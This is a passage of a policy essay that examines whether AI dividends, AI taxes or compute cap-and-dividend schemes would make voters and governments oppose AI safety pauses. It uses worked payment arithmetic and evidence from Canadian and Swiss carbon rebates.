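Congress could also tie the payment to the whole economy. A payment of 1% of American output per person would be about $900. If AI accounted for a tenth of output and a restriction cut AI's output by 10%, the payment would fall by $9. If AI accounted for half of output, the payment would fall by $45. Recipients would still share in AI's growth, but they would have much less to lose from a restriction than the owners of a pure AI fund.

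The dividend Alex Bores proposed, according to Axios, would begin only after AI had displaced many workers, so nobody would lose payments if AI were paused before then. A pause might even prevent the job losses that would trigger the payments.

### Whether taxes create the same dependence

Moving from public shares to taxes, as Sanders and Schneier prefer, would reduce the conflict of interest without removing it. A finance ministry that relied on $350 billion from an AI tax would also dislike losing that revenue, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) includes political capture among the dangers of AI taxes.

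Taxes do have some advantages over shares. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over decades, so it can fall as soon as a government announces a pause. Tax revenue falls only when taxable activity falls. A tax office also has no fiduciary duty to make the industry more valuable, and the government can offset lost revenue by raising the rate. Companies would oppose a higher rate, so a government that taxed them would still be at odds with them on at least one issue.

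Faivre and Cen want AI taxes to help pay for oversight, which governments often underfund. But if a regulator's budget came directly from a token tax, the regulator would lose money whenever it blocked a popular model. Congress could avoid this by giving the regulator a fixed budget, regardless of how much the tax raises.

Congress could similarly tax AI and save the proceeds in a fund that owned few AI shares. Suppose the tax raised $350 billion a year and then, for one year, only half that. If the money went straight to citizens, each would lose $512 that year. If it went into a fund that paid out 5% annually, the missing deposit would reduce each citizen's later cheques by about $26 a year.

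Such a dividend would grow slowly. The first year's deposits would pay each person only $51 a year. If the fund's returns just covered its payouts, it would need twenty years of deposits to pay $1,000. A government that wanted voters to notice a cheque before the next election would find the wait hard to accept. The government could also protect the AI industry to keep the fund growing, as Norway does with oil.

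### Smoothing and guaranteeing the cheque

A five-year average is one way to spread the effect of a restriction over time. Another, which Yale University uses in a similar form for its endowment, is to base most of each payment on the previous one:

this year's payment = 80% of last year's payment + 20% of (payout rate × fund value per person)

If a smoothed payment had been steady at $1,000 a year and the fund then permanently lost 10% of its value, the payment would be $20 lower in the first year, $36 lower in the second and $67 lower in the fifth. The reduction would gradually approach $100 a year. If the fund recovered after one year, each recipient would still lose about $100 in total, mostly after the pause had ended. Smoothing may therefore make a short pause easier to pass, though an AI company could still tell recipients how much they would lose over the next ten years.

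Under a guarantee, the Treasury would top up each payment to its earlier level during a pause. For the Sanders fund, this would cost $35 billion a year if payments fell by 10% and $175 billion if they halved. The fund could save for this by holding back a tenth of its payouts for five years, which would cover five years of the smaller loss or one year of the larger. Recipients would pay for the guarantee through cheques about $102 lower in each of those five years.

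Nobody could say exactly how much of a fall in AI shares a pause had caused. If the Treasury instead made up every loss during a pause, recipients would have a reason to want a pause whenever the market was falling, and to keep it until prices recovered. A fixed payment of $100 to each recipient for each year of a pause would be simpler, because the government would not need to work out why share prices had moved. It would cost about $34 billion a year.

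Either promise would shift the loss from recipients to the Treasury. A finance minister would then have two reasons to want the pause to end, because AI tax revenue would be falling while the government had to make up everyone's payments. Guarantees are therefore most useful if voters are the main obstacle to a restriction, and they could do harm if the government is the main obstacle.

### Passing restrictions first

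If strict rules applied before a fund acquired its shares, the share prices would already reflect those rules, and so would the first cheque. The law could also give a regulator standing power to block a model that failed a safety test. The regulator could then ban a model later without a vote in Congress, and recipients who opposed the ban would have to persuade Congress to take that power away.

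American procedure makes a dividend more likely to pass before safety restrictions. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, while most other legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. They count this as an advantage of AI taxes, but it also means that a party with a narrow majority could create an AI dividend years before it could pass a pause or a compute limit. Supporters of restrictions could insist that a dividend law take effect only after a safety law did, but they might have to give up the dividend if the safety law failed.

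### Whether later governments would keep these promises

To win support for a pause, a government could promise to protect the cheque. Once the pause was in force, the government would save $35 billion a year by breaking the promise. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this kind of problem in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977). The promise will not win over voters who expect the government to break it.

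Alaska's legislature and Norway's parliament have both departed from rules for their funds, so voters have reason to doubt that such rules will hold. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled that workers have no contractual right to Social Security benefits, so Congress can change them.

A constitutional amendment would be harder to reverse, but also much harder to pass. Congress could instead give everyone a government bond that paid $1,000 a year. Stopping the payments would mean defaulting on federal debt, which any government would be very reluctant to do. At an interest rate of 5%, the bonds would add about $7 trillion to the debt.

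Recipients would probably defend a guarantee, as pensioners defend pensions. The political pressure that critics fear would then help households afford the pause. But rules that few people notice, such as a limit on AI shares in a diversified fund, would have no such defenders, and a later government could quietly drop them when AI shares were rising.

### Selling permits for compute

Another design, cap-and-dividend, would make the payment rise when a government restricted AI. Under this design, a government limits an activity, sells permits for it and pays the proceeds equally to citizens. For AI, the government would limit the total computing power that companies could use for AI in a year and auction permits for that amount.

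A simple illustration shows how the dividend would change with the strictness of the limit. Let x be the amount of compute the cap allows, as a fraction of what companies would use without one. With linear demand, the permit price rises in equal steps as the cap tightens:

permit price = P × (1 − x)

P is the price at which companies would stop buying permits altogether. If Q is the compute they would use without a cap, the government sells x × Q permits, so

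permit revenue = P × Q × x × (1 − x)

As x falls from 1 to ½, revenue grows because the rise in price outweighs the drop in the number of permits. Below ½, the higher price no longer makes up for having fewer permits, and revenue falls. The slope of revenue is P × Q × (1 − 2x), which is zero at x = ½. The table sets P × Q so that the highest possible payment is $1,000.

| Compute allowed | Permit price, as a share of P | Yearly payment per person |
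|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $0 |
| 90% | 10% | $360 |
| 75% | 25% | $750 |
| 50% | 50% | $1,000 |
| 25% | 75% | $750 |
| 10% | 90% | $360 |
| 0% | No permits sold | $0 |

Recipients would gain from moderate limits but lose their whole payment under a complete ban. They would also lose it if the government removed the cap, so they would have a reason to defend an existing limit against the industry. This is the opposite of the effect that critics fear from AI shares, but it holds only up to a point. If safety required a 90% cut in compute, recipients would oppose the last part of that cut.

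Recipients would gain financially from a looser cap every time demand for compute grew. If demand doubled at every price while the cap stayed at half of the old unrestricted use, the payment would rise from $1,000 to $1,500, and doubling the cap as well would raise it to $2,000. Demand might also not be linear. If companies needed compute so badly that a 10% cut always raised the price by more than 11%, revenue would keep rising as the cap was lowered well below half of unrestricted use.

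The size of the payment also doesn't reflect what users lose. At the 50% cap, higher prices and forgone use would cost $1,500 per person on average, and the dividend would return $1,000, leaving a net cost of $500 before counting any safety benefit. Most of the cost would fall first on companies that use a lot of AI, so many individuals could still receive more than they lose.

*AI 2040*, a scenario the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes a plan of this kind. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and governments sell permits for compute and robots. Most of the American fees go to all adults as a "Citizen's Dividend", which starts at $45,000 each in 2032, according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*. Payments that large would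 cost about $12 trillion a year, roughly two-fifths of today's American output, so they depend on the extraordinary growth the scenario assumes.

In the scenario, compute keeps growing under the cap, and the pause in the mid-2030s limits how capable AI becomes. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise a podcast about the plan, report that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The pause need not cut the dividend, because companies would still buy permits to run existing systems. A government that wanted to stop only training could do something similar now by selling permits to run models and regulating training separately. But people without wages would depend almost entirely on permit sales, so they would have strong reasons to resist any later cut in the compute available for running models.

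Permit schemes do not always include a dividend. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would give companies free, tradable permits for running models. They want to reward efficiency, and fear that companies would move abroad if they had to buy the permits. Each company would get more permits as its output rose, so the scheme would not firmly cap total compute. It would also not limit training, which is what a pause would stop. Citizens would receive nothing from the scheme, so they would have no financial reason to support or oppose it.

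### What carbon rebates did to public opinion

Canada and Switzerland have tried something close to cap-and-dividend by charging for carbon emissions and returning much of the money to residents, so a higher charge brought larger payments. Many economists hoped these rebates would make people support the charge. Matto Mildenberger, Erick Lachapelle, Kathryn Harrison and Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen tested whether they did in "Limited Impacts of Carbon Tax Rebate Programmes on Public Support for Carbon Pricing" (2022).

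Researchers surveyed people in five Canadian provinces up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the federal carbon charge and its rebate began. Residents of two of the provinces, Ontario and Saskatchewan, received the rebate in 2019. The first survey had 3,313 respondents, of whom 899 completed all five. Support for carbon pricing in Ontario ended within two percentage points of where it had started, while in Saskatchewan it rose by five points, to 32%.

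Many people did not know they had been paid. Just after the rebates arrived, 55% of respondents in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan correctly said they had received one. Their average estimates of the amount were about a third too low in Ontario and 40% too low in Saskatchewan. The government had paid the rebate as a credit on income tax returns, where it was easy to miss.

In a later survey, Mildenberger and colleagues showed a random half of 605 respondents in the two provinces a tax form with their own household's rebate on it. Seeing the form did not measurably raise support, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small effect. It made people, especially Conservatives, more likely to think that the charge cost them more than they got back, even though about 80% of households received more than they paid.

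Swiss residents knew even less about their rebate, which they received as a discount on their health insurance worth 5.35 francs a month in 2019. In a survey of 1,050 people that December, only 12% knew that the revenue went back to the public, though the scheme was more than ten years old. Respondents who were told about the discount became slightly more favourable to the existing charge, by about 0.2 on a four-point scale, but not measurably more willing to raise it. In 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have increased both the charge and the rebate.

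Canada then made its payments easier to see by sending them separately every three months from 2022 and renaming them the Canada Carbon Rebate in 2024. That year a family of four in Ontario received at least C$1,120. The Conservatives still campaigned to "axe the tax", and on 1 April 2025 the new prime minister, Mark Carney, whose Liberal Party had introduced the scheme, cut the consumer charge to zero. The last rebates went out that month, and no large movement of recipients formed to save the scheme.

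The Canadian evidence is discouraging for anyone hoping to win support for AI restrictions by sharing permit revenue with citizens. Party loyalty shaped opinions of carbon pricing much more than the rebate did. At the end of the study, 81% of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan favoured carbon pricing, compared with 13% of Conservatives. An AI scheme might do somewhat better, because most people would notice higher compute prices less than higher petrol prices. The Sanders dividend would also pay a family of four about five times as much as Ontario's rebate.

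The same results should reassure people who fear that a dividend would create opposition to safety rules, but to a lesser degree. A payment that people overlook or underestimate gives them little reason to fight a restriction. Canadians accepted the end of a visible payment, but they got cheaper petrol at the same time. Recipients of an AI dividend would see a smaller cheque during a pause, while the benefit might be an accident that never happened. Alaskans, whose dividend comes with no obvious charge, have defended it much harder than Canadians defended theirs.

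Attitudes to AI may also be easier to change than attitudes to carbon taxes. Majorities of both American parties now support mandatory safety standards, so a recipient who hears that a pause would cut the next cheque has no clear party position to follow. If the parties became as divided over AI as Canada's were over carbon taxes, the dividend would probably matter less to most recipients than their party's view.
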